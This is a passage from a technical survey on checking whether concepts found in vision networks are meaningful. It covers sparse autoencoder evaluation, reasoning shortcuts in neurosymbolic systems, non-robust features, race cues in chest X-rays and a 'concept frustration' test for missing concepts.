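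Most entries scored much lower than 0.76. The researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision model and image collection, and the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Every combination explained at least 89% of the variation in the vectors, including the one that averaged 0.02. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero in the combination they checked, so the scores reflect something about the images.

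They then compared the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality across these combinations. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory predicts. The autointerpretability score wasn't strongly correlated with any other measure, including the monosemanticity score, which is also meant to measure interpretability and is based on whether the images that activate an entry resemble each other. A supplier could therefore choose whichever measure made its dictionary look best.

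The low averages may be partly due to how these autoencoders were set up. In one design, about half of the 12,288 entries were active for a typical patch, and in another about a fifth were, so neither was very sparse. The third design used at most 100 entries per patch and averaged 0.35, compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score can result from the captioning. Still, on one set of DINOv2 vectors for birds, the autoencoder's entries scored 0.35, not much higher than the 0.28 for the network's own coordinates without an autoencoder.

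### Comparing entries with annotated images

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested entries using human annotations instead of captions. They used the bird collection CUB, which has labels for 312 attributes, and a collection of everyday scenes. They treated each entry as either on or off for an image and looked for the entries that best matched each attribute. Allowing up to three entries per attribute worked better than allowing one, because a dictionary may split "striped belly" into an entry for stripes and another for bellies.

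A match could still come from something that usually accompanies the attribute. So they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted, and removed the failed edits by hand. The entries matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

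where Δ_add is the average change for the attribute added and Δ_rem the average change for the one removed, counting "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. If every pair behaved as it should, Δ_add would be 1, Δ_rem would be −1 and the score would be 2.

This score fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. The older measures did much worse on the same check. The monosemanticity score hardly distinguished the trained autoencoder from the untrained one, and a measure of how well the entries preserve similarities between images was higher for the untrained one.

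In the design that keeps the k largest activations, larger dictionaries matched bird attributes better up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary makes it easier to find an entry that matches an attribute for the wrong reason. The result can't be applied directly to Fel and colleagues' 32,000 entries for patches, because the dictionaries tested here had at most 4,096 entries and described whole images, but it is a reason to run the same test on them.

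All the dictionaries also matched the attributes much worse than classifiers trained with labels on the full vectors did. The missing information was in the vectors, but no small group of entries captured it. An attribute may therefore affect what an agent does even if it has no entry in the dictionary.

### Random dictionaries and repeated runs

Among tens of thousands of entries, some will fit a name by luck. To measure the effect of luck in language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with one part fixed at random values. Their strongest baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder, on a test where guessing would give 0.5. When they edited facts by changing entries, the baseline scored 0.73 and the normally trained autoencoder 0.72.

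These numbers make the case look stronger than it is, because that baseline wasn't entirely random. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A unit vector can meet that limit and still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. When the directions could not move, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, clearly below the trained autoencoder's. So training does seem to add something, but a high interpretability score alone is poor evidence that it has.

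Another check is to repeat the training with a different random start. An entry that reflects something in the vision model should reappear. Researchers pair up the entries of the two dictionaries and measure the cosine similarity within each pair. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a pair as a match if the similarity exceeds 0.7. That is far more than chance would produce in a space of 768 dimensions, but it allows the two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, which is too far to assume that the same name fits both.

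Independent runs often produce quite different dictionaries, so Fel and colleagues chose an "archetypal" design that earlier tests had reported to be stable. In this design, every entry is a weighted average of real vectors. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show that those tests gave every archetypal run the same starting dictionary. The runs agreed perfectly before training began, so their agreement at the end proved little. When Brzozowski and Chung used different random starts on a language model, the archetypal dictionaries ended up about 0.35 apart, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest entry, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries.

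They found a second problem that affects DINOv2 directly. Its vectors have a large average, which makes the starting entries point in similar directions. Subtracting that average reduced the entries' mean cosine similarity from 0.30 to about zero, so comparisons that skip this step overstate the agreement. Many of the 32,000 entries might well reappear from a different start, but the reported stability of the archetypal design is no longer a reason to assume that they would.

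An unstable entry can still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable entries carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable entries have little effect individually, but they tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across runs. Two runs can find the same plane and divide it along different axes, in which case it would be more accurate to name the plane than either axis. Better training may also make entries more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each entry's encoder weights more closely to its dictionary direction, which made independent runs on a language model agree more.

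### Changing an entry and observing the effect

Looking at more images can't always separate properties that occur together, such as a pale tail and a spread tail. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the entry and turn the result back into a picture. They replace a patch's vector x with

x′ = x + (γ − 1)z_k d_k,

where z_k is the activation of entry k and d_k its direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the entry's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it. Because they add the change to the original vector and not to its reconstruction, everything the autoencoder missed stays in place. Another network then draws an image from the edited vectors. For one bird entry, the top images left it unclear whether the entry concerned the color of the tail, its pose or flight. Increasing the entry turned the tail white.

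To test whether such pictures help, they gave an AI model different kinds of evidence about an entry and asked which of two similar images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For DINOv3 on a collection of North American bird images, accuracy was 62.8% with a written description and 66.3% with the top images. Adding images that hardly activate the entry raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding the edited pictures as well raised it to 74.8%. The edited pictures helped in seven of eight such comparisons, but the weakly activating images, which are much easier to obtain, helped more. The test pairs were deliberately difficult, but 62.8% is still a poor result for anyone who plans to rely on the description alone.

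The edits are also imprecise. For entries that describe patches, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Some of what appears in the picture may come from the network that generates it.

Showing that an agent's decision depends on an entry requires changing that entry inside the agent, as with a concept found by a probe. If the opticon stores the toy vectors for the thermostat and the pressure switch, and the robot photographs the thermostat, the cosine similarities are 1 and 0.996, so the robot answers "thermostat". Removing the dial entry lowers them to 0.895 and 0.890, but the answer stays the same. Replacing the photograph's vector with its reconstruction makes the two scores exactly equal. The robot's choice between these parts therefore depends on the residue that the reconstruction leaves out, and explaining the choice by the housing and the dial would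 be wrong even if both entries were named perfectly.

### What to ask before accepting a name

If a supplier says that an entry in its robot's vision system means "thermostat", a reviewer should ask for the following:

1. **Images from the whole range of activations.** These should include weak activations and parts that look like thermostats, along with how often the entry is active without a thermostat and inactive with one.
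2. **A prediction test on new images.** The supplier should fix the name first and report the errors, since a correlation of 0.76 can hide a response to blue sky.
3. **The same search in an untrained autoencoder of the same size.** If its best entry fits "thermostat" nearly as well, the match is probably luck.
4. **Several runs from different random starts.** The supplier should subtract the average vector before comparing entries and report the actual similarities, not just the share above 0.7.
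5. **Pairs of photographs that differ only in the part.** The entry should switch off when someone removes the thermostat and leaves its housing, and stay off when a pressure switch takes its place.
6. **A test of the residue.** If a simple classifier can tell thermostats from pressure switches using only what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the named entries are an incomplete account of the vector.
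7. **The effect on the robot's answer.** Someone should remove the entry from the vector and see whether the robot still identifies the part as a thermostat.

The first five tests concern the name. An entry that passes them is useful for searching photographs or spotting mislabelled parts, but it must also pass the last two before the supplier can cite it as a reason for what the robot did.

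## Checking that concepts mean what the rules assume

In a neurosymbolic system, a network turns an image into named concepts, and fixed rules written by people derive the answer from those concepts. Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so designers often train the network on final answers alone. The network may then learn the wrong meanings for the concepts, even if the rules are correct and every answer is right.

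A simple example uses "exclusive or", a rule whose output is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and applies the rule to them, but its training data labels only the output, not the digits. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). Flipping both bits never changes whether they differ, so the network gets every answer right while misreading every digit, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

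This is a reasoning shortcut. Unlike leakage, it can occur without extra information hidden in the concept values, which can all be zeros and ones.

### The red light and the pedestrian

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, based on the BDD-OIA collection of dashcam images. The rule is that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever either is present and never reports a pedestrian, and someone then reuses it in an ambulance with a new rule that in an emergency the vehicle may go unless there is a pedestrian.

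| On the road | Network's report | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go (right) | Go (right) |
| Red light | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (right) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |

Under the ordinary rule, the network makes no mistakes that training could correct. But the same network makes the ambulance drive at people under the emergency rule, even though both rules are correct.

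Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if people need only the answers and the rules stay the same. The car in the table stops whenever it should, but its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian would be a red light that isn't there. Anyone who relied on that explanation would be misled even before the rule changed.

Agents that learn from rewards can have the same problem. If an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door, it can swap the two names and still earn the full reward, but it would then fetch the pickaxe when someone asks for only the gem. A LEIA's opticon entries come from labelled examples, which gives some protection against such swaps. That protection would weaken if designers instead trained the robot's vision on whether mechanics accepted its advice, because two different parts can lead to the same advice.

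### Defining and counting shortcuts

Let g be the list of true concept values in an image and β(g) the answer that the rules give for it. Let α be the function that turns the true values into the ones the network reports. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it and

α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The number of shortcuts is the number of assignments α the network could learn that keep all the training answers right, minus 1 for the correct assignment. This count covers only networks that always output the same concept values for the same true values. A network can also mix several shortcuts, using each with some probability.

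The count is easy if training includes every combination of concepts and the network can learn any α. When M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can report each of them as any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. Multiplying these numbers for all the answers and subtracting 1 gives the number of shortcuts. For "exclusive or", two combinations lead to each answer, so there are

2² × 2² − 1 = 15

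shortcuts. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ − 1 = 26. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

Some rules allow no shortcuts. For example, if the answer is 2c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are yes-or-no concepts, each of the four combinations gives a different number, so a network that always answers correctly must have both concepts right.

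When the rules provide most of the training signal, a network can also satisfy them trivially. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian can't break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this problem separately.

### When the rules leave only one meaning

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (April 2026), Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the problem as a puzzle in which each of the network's outputs must get a different name and the named outputs must satisfy all the rules. The system is free of shortcuts if the intended assignment of names is the only solution.

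They prove that this requires a property called discrimination, which means that swapping two names in a valid assignment must break a rule. If only one assignment is valid, swapping two names produces a different one, which must be invalid. The ordinary driving rule fails this condition because swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" changes no answer.

Discrimination isn't sufficient, though. Suppose three outputs should be named 0, 1 and 2, in that order, and the rules require each output to be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. The correct assignment (0, 1, 2) satisfies the rules, but so do the shortcuts (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but moving all three along by one doesn't. Checking every pair of concepts for possible swaps would therefore miss both shortcuts, although labelling one output would remove them.

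A few labels can sometimes rule out many wrong assignments. In another of their examples, four outputs must each get a different name from 0 to 3, with the first and last adding up to 3 and the middle two also adding up to 3. Eight assignments work. Learning the correct name of the first output leaves two, and then learning the name of the second leaves one. In general, if there are k shortcuts and r names, identifying the right assignment takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up.

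Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules. But their software took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks. It found 35 shortcuts for one set of digit sums, but only one when every name had to be used exactly once. On two driving benchmarks, it stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Those two searches used only a few synthetic examples, so full training data might rule out many of the shortcuts.

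They then tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the names of outputs one at a time. The digit-sum task needed two fixed names, while BDD-OIA needed all 21, which amounts to labelling every concept. On the other driving benchmark, the procedure reportedly failed within 100 steps. That is hard to reconcile with its description, since each step fixes another of the 21 outputs, so none would be left after 21 steps.

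In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) found a broader problem in August. The analysis of symmetries assumes that all outputs take their names from one shared list, which has as many names as there are outputs. Four of the eight benchmarks don't fit this assumption. The driving benchmarks, for instance, have about 20 detectors that each output only yes or no. The theorem and the counterexample still hold, but the results for those four benchmarks depend on a translation that the original framework doesn't specify.

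Xu also looked at which shortcuts appear in trained networks. In digit arithmetic, 94 of 40,000 evaluations across ten training runs had the right answer but the wrong digits. All 94 occurred where the rule multiplied by zero, which gives zero whatever the other digit is. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead. About two-thirds of the 94 cases could have come from ordinary misreadings that happened to leave the answer unchanged. Rules that permit shortcuts therefore don't always produce many, but the rules can show where to look for them.

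### Concept labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that one labelled image per digit shows what each digit looks like, which distinguishes between digit assignments that fit the answers equally well. The network still has to apply that information to all the unlabelled images.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with prototypes. The network computes vectors for the labelled images of each concept, and their average becomes the concept's prototype. For a new image with vector z, the probability of concept c is

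p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − m_k‖²),

where m_c is the prototype of c and the sum covers all the competing concepts. Training then has to satisfy the rules while keeping images close to the prototypes they resemble.

They tested this on digit pairs labelled only with their sum, using three established ways of combining networks with rules. The table gives F1 scores for recognising the digits, where 1 is perfect. The "entropy term" rewards a network for using all the concepts about equally often.

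| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The same labels and an entropy term | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Pretraining on one image per digit and altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes from one image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Ten labelled images used as prototypes worked far better than labels for every 4 and 9. In theory, Takemura and colleagues could remove all the shortcuts from this benchmark by fixing two names, but labels for two digits helped little here without the entropy term. Evidently, leaving only one correct solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

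On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94, though pretraining on the labelled images reached 0.91. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

The results for driving were much weaker. With 126 images labelled for all 21 concepts, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, less than the variation between runs. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster in the vector space, which is more plausible for handwritten 7s than for pedestrians in crowded streets. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed all the shortcuts. Good results on digits are therefore poor evidence that a remedy will work for driving.

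### Using several tasks

Training one network on several tasks that share concepts can also help, because a wrong meaning must then give the right answers in every task to go unnoticed. Suppose a network that classifies one digit at a time is trained only on the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), with their sums, 9 and 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to label the four digits that give the correct sums. If the network must also predict whether the first digit in each pair is larger, 15 of those ways remain.

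Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead. This leaves four readings, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, although they say it leaves only the correct one. Using all three tasks does leave only the correct reading, but each extra task needs its own labels. Their mistake shows that shortcuts are easy to miss even in a tiny example, so designers should count the remaining assignments by computer.

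### Restricting the network and adding rules

Designers can also limit what the network is able to learn. If the network reads each bit separately in the "exclusive or" task, it can't mix information from the two, and the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to 1, leaving only the flip.

When a network applies the same reader to each digit, two conditions are together sufficient to make the reader learn every digit correctly: training includes every pair of identical digits, and each such pair gives a different answer. Addition meets the second condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but "exclusive or" does not because both pairs give 0.

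Separate processing is harder for street scenes. The ordinary driving rule would allow no shortcuts if the "red light" value could depend only on red lights and the "pedestrian" value only on pedestrians. But red lights and pedestrians appear in the same image, so another system would first have to separate them, and it could make mistakes.

An ontology can supply further rules, for instance that a traffic light is never red and green at once. Five combinations of red light, green light and pedestrian obey this rule and mean "stop". Without the rule, the network could report each of them as any of seven combinations and still stop, which makes 7⁵ = 16,807 possible assignments. The rule reduces this to 5⁵ = 3,125, but the network can still satisfy it by misreporting the green light as well.

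Song and Hoehndorf (2026) prove in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that one mistaken rule can make training break down if it excludes a combination that occurs. They instead multiply the weight of a forbidden combination by e^(−w), where w is the rule's strength. At w = 2, the combination keeps about 14% of its weight, so strong evidence from the images can still outweigh the rule. They also find that an ontology helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open. Thousands of correct statements about vehicles would not help the driving network unless some of them separated pedestrians from red lights.

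### Making the ambiguity visible

If nobody can remove a shortcut, the system can at least report its uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for the meanings that the training data can't separate, and argues that a network should spread its probability evenly over them. Most networks instead assign high probability to just one.

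Part of the reason is that many systems predict each concept independently. For the digits (1, 0) under "exclusive or", the network should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. If it predicts the digits independently, it can only represent this uncertainty by giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being 0 or 1. All four combinations then have a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Training on answers therefore pushes the network away from representing its uncertainty.

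The bears method avoids this by training several networks and rewarding them for learning different meanings for the concepts. One network might call pedestrians "red light" while another does the reverse, so their average is uncertain about both concepts but still confident about green lights. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, and its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as with bears. Both methods can help people choose which concepts to label first, but neither corrects the concepts.

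### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

Inspecting the rules can't reveal whether a particular network has learned a shortcut, because the rules are the same either way. Counting assignments shows only which mistakes are possible. Accuracy can't reveal a shortcut either, even on a held-out test set with the same rule and the same kinds of scene, because a shortcut by definition gives the right answer for every combination that occurs in training. Even a formal proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true doesn't establish that it stops for people.

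Comparing the network's concept values with labels that people made by looking at the images can reveal a shortcut. For the driving network, the test images should include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians. A table of true against reported concepts would then show the fault, because every pedestrian would appear under "red light". *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also uses an emergency vehicle to show why a correct answer isn't enough. Testing the network's concepts with the emergency rule would expose this confusion too, but would miss any confusion that leaves the new answers unchanged.

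Summary scores can hide what the full table shows. One of them, concept collapse, is

1 − p / m,

where m is the number of true combinations and p is the number of different combinations the network reports. The driving network reports only two of four, so its collapse is 0.5. The network that flips every bit has a collapse of 0, the best possible score, even though it gets every digit wrong.

Without concept labels, one can train several networks from different random starts and compare the concepts they assign to the same images. If the networks all answer correctly but assign different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the concepts are right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

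## Finding what the human ontology leaves out

Even if every concept in an ontology means what the rules assume, a network's vectors may contain useful information that none of the concepts covers. The agent's explanation will then omit that information, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Two studies, one of everyday photographs in 2019 and one of X-rays in 2022, showed that networks do learn such information. Researchers have since tried to identify it and to find ways of detecting when a concept is missing.

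### Patterns that people don't see

In an adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice makes a network misclassify an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these errors involve patterns that help predict the right answer, although people can't see them. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the network.

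They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of min_δ [y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature passes only the first test, while a feature such as "has ears" should pass both, because hiding an animal's ears takes a large change.

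Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A training set made this way looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
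|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, because in the random version a little of the accuracy could come from visible features. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call real dogs cats and fail the test. Yet the new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. It must have learned from the patterns that the alterations added.

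Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. That seems right for the part of a decision that depends on these patterns, but the experiment doesn't measure how large that part is. It shows that a network can learn from them when little else is available.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but accompany visible ones, while others respond to peculiarities of the dataset. People may therefore be able to describe more of these features than the altered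 images suggest.

### Reading race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Their three collections of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network's score for a racial group is higher for a random patient in that group than for a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The main networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other collections.

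*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at predicting a patient's race from medical images. To find out how models can do it, Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations one by one. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave only 0.65.

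They also tried to locate the information within the image. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Networks still did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 4 × 4 pixels lowered performance but left it above chance.

A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the claim that disease doesn't explain the predictions. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to train on, but disease could still be part of the explanation.

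The cues are now better understood. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether they lie in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that a count of the pixels of each shade was enough to identify race. It also recounts a 2024 finding that technical settings, such as the position the X-ray was taken from, contribute a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found the cues mostly outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artifacts.

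These results concern what a network can detect when trained to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues also write that models appear to use this ability to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments didn't test that. Sutariya and Petersen summarise later evidence that networks trained to diagnose chest disease encode race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic networks rely on race little, if at all. Other networks may rely on it more. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites its authors' earlier finding that Alzheimer's classifiers exploit sex and race through cues that people can't see.

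### Artifact or real regularity?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that some such features are artifacts, a third category alongside signal and noise. An artifact helps prediction, but the method of observation partly creates it. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun is, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain German forest in bright sunlight. The jagged pattern in his vision predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't a feature of the forest.

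Buckner also warns against dismissing whatever people can't perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts that are real even though we can't see them. He connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect emeralds to be green rather than "grue", meaning green before some date and blue afterwards. W. V. Quine answered that evolution tuned our senses to properties that helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some reason to trust familiar categories, but no reason to think unfamiliar ones are useless.

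Buckner proposes three kinds of evidence for deciding a particular case:

- **How the feature arises.** Checkerboard patterns in generated images looked puzzling until researchers traced them to the step size of one operation in the network. Changing the operation reduced them.
- **Whether it appears with different methods.** A feature that turns up in networks of different designs is less likely to be a product of one design.
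- **What happens when someone changes it.** Taking migraine medicine would remove the pattern in Buckner's vision but leave the forest as it was. If adjusting a feature of a protein reliably made it fold as intended, the feature would probably be real.

Comparing methods gives mixed results for Ilyas and colleagues' patterns. Networks of five designs learned from the altered images, and those that learned best were also the easiest to fool with changes computed for the original network. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels. The patterns may therefore depend partly on the training method.

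Predicting race from chest X-rays gave similar results across network designs and hospitals. That rules out a quirk of one network, but not a habit that hospitals share, such as X-raying some groups of patients in bed more often than others. In heart ultrasound, by contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to rely on known confounders. A direct test would be to X-ray the same person with different settings. If the predicted race changed, the cue would come from the procedure rather than the patient's body.

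Buckner adds that whether something is an artifact depends on what people want to know. A cue from the X-ray machine's settings is real information about how a hospital takes pictures, but it would be an artifact in a diagnosis of pneumonia. So a reviewer has to ask whether a cue is an artifact for a particular decision, rather than for the network in general.

### Concept frustration

These methods start from a feature someone already suspects. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of a missing concept in the relations between the concepts people already have.

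Their example is a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But the traveller can get closer to both at once by diving into the ocean. Explaining this requires a third concept, depth.

Both distances fall as depth increases, so depth makes them move together. Along the surface, they move in opposite directions. Parisini and colleagues turn this conflict into a test of signs. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions that a concept bottleneck model learns for the two known concepts, and let d be an unnamed direction found by a sparse autoencoder. With s as a measure of similarity between −1 and 1, the three are frustrated if

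sign of s(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d).

For instance, the similarities might be −0.5 between the two distances, −0.5 between the first distance and depth, and −0.4 between the second distance and depth. The last two have a positive product, 0.2, but the first is negative, so the triple is frustrated with a strength of 0.2. The score for a pair of known concepts is the strength of its most frustrating direction, or zero if it has none. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

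### Weighting similarity by the task

The ordinary cosine counts every difference between two directions, even one that makes no difference to the answer. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a separate small network on the task and use it to weight the comparison:

s(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd), where F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

Here p is the probability that this network assigns to the answer "yes", and g is the gradient of its raw score, which is how the score changes when each number in the vector changes slightly. The average covers only inputs where the network is unsure, with p between 0.2 and 0.8. If F were the identity matrix, s would be the ordinary cosine.

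The weighting can reverse the sign of the similarity. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the second coordinate hardly affects the answer, F might have 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weighted similarity is then 0.91 / 1.09, or about 0.83.

Under this formula, the test depends on the small network's sensitivity changing from one input to another. If the network were linear, g would be the same for every input and F would record only one direction. Every similarity would then be 1, −1 or undefined, and the signs would always agree, so the test could never detect frustration.

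### The simulated Earths

To test the measure, Parisini and colleagues simulated a search for treasure on a round Earth and on a flat one, 50 times each, with 8,000 locations per simulation. They represented each location by 64 numbers, each a random linear mixture of the two distances and depth, with some noise added. The task was to predict whether the treasure lay within a certain radius. The bottleneck model had labels for the two distances but not for depth.

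With the task-weighted measure, the average frustration was 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one (p = 0.0054). With the ordinary cosine, the averages were 0.045 and 0.049, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.118), so the weighting was necessary to tell the two worlds apart.

A score by itself is hard to interpret, though. On the flat Earth, depth doesn't affect the two distances, so the theory predicts no frustration, but the average score was 0.126. Someone who measured 0.15 for a real system wouldn't know whether a concept was missing. The researchers also tried five ranges for p and chose the one with the strongest effect, which makes the reported p-value somewhat too low. The round Earth did score higher than the flat Earth with all five ranges.

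The test has a more basic limit in the flat Earth example. Depth is also missing from the list of concepts there, and it still affects how far away the treasure is. But depth doesn't disturb the relation between the known concepts, so the test isn't designed to find it. Low frustration is therefore no evidence that an ontology is complete.

Parisini and colleagues also used 600 artificial datasets to test whether frustration harms a bottleneck model. The model was right 71.8% of the time when the missing concepts reinforced the relations among the known ones, and 69.9% when they opposed those relations. An ordinary network scored 93.6% in both cases. When the missing concepts were unrelated to the known ones, the bottleneck model scored 78.3%, so opposition accounted for only a small part of the loss in accuracy.

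Their formula for the best accuracy that the known concepts allow doesn't explain the loss either. It is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(A/B),

where A measures the part of the answer that the known concepts can predict and B the part they can't. Related missing concepts usually increased A and left B unchanged, so accuracy should have risen. The trained models instead predicted the known concepts much less accurately, which points to a problem in how they learned those concepts.

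### Sarcasm and seabirds

The two tests on real data each began with two known concepts and then added a missing third, which the researchers had chosen because it formed a frustrated triple with them. The language task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with intensity. The vision task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern.

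Adding the third concept reduced the task-weighted frustration in both tasks (p = 0.0488 each time), while the ordinary cosine did not change significantly. Average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.5% for sarcasm and from 63.9% to 75.5% for birds, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

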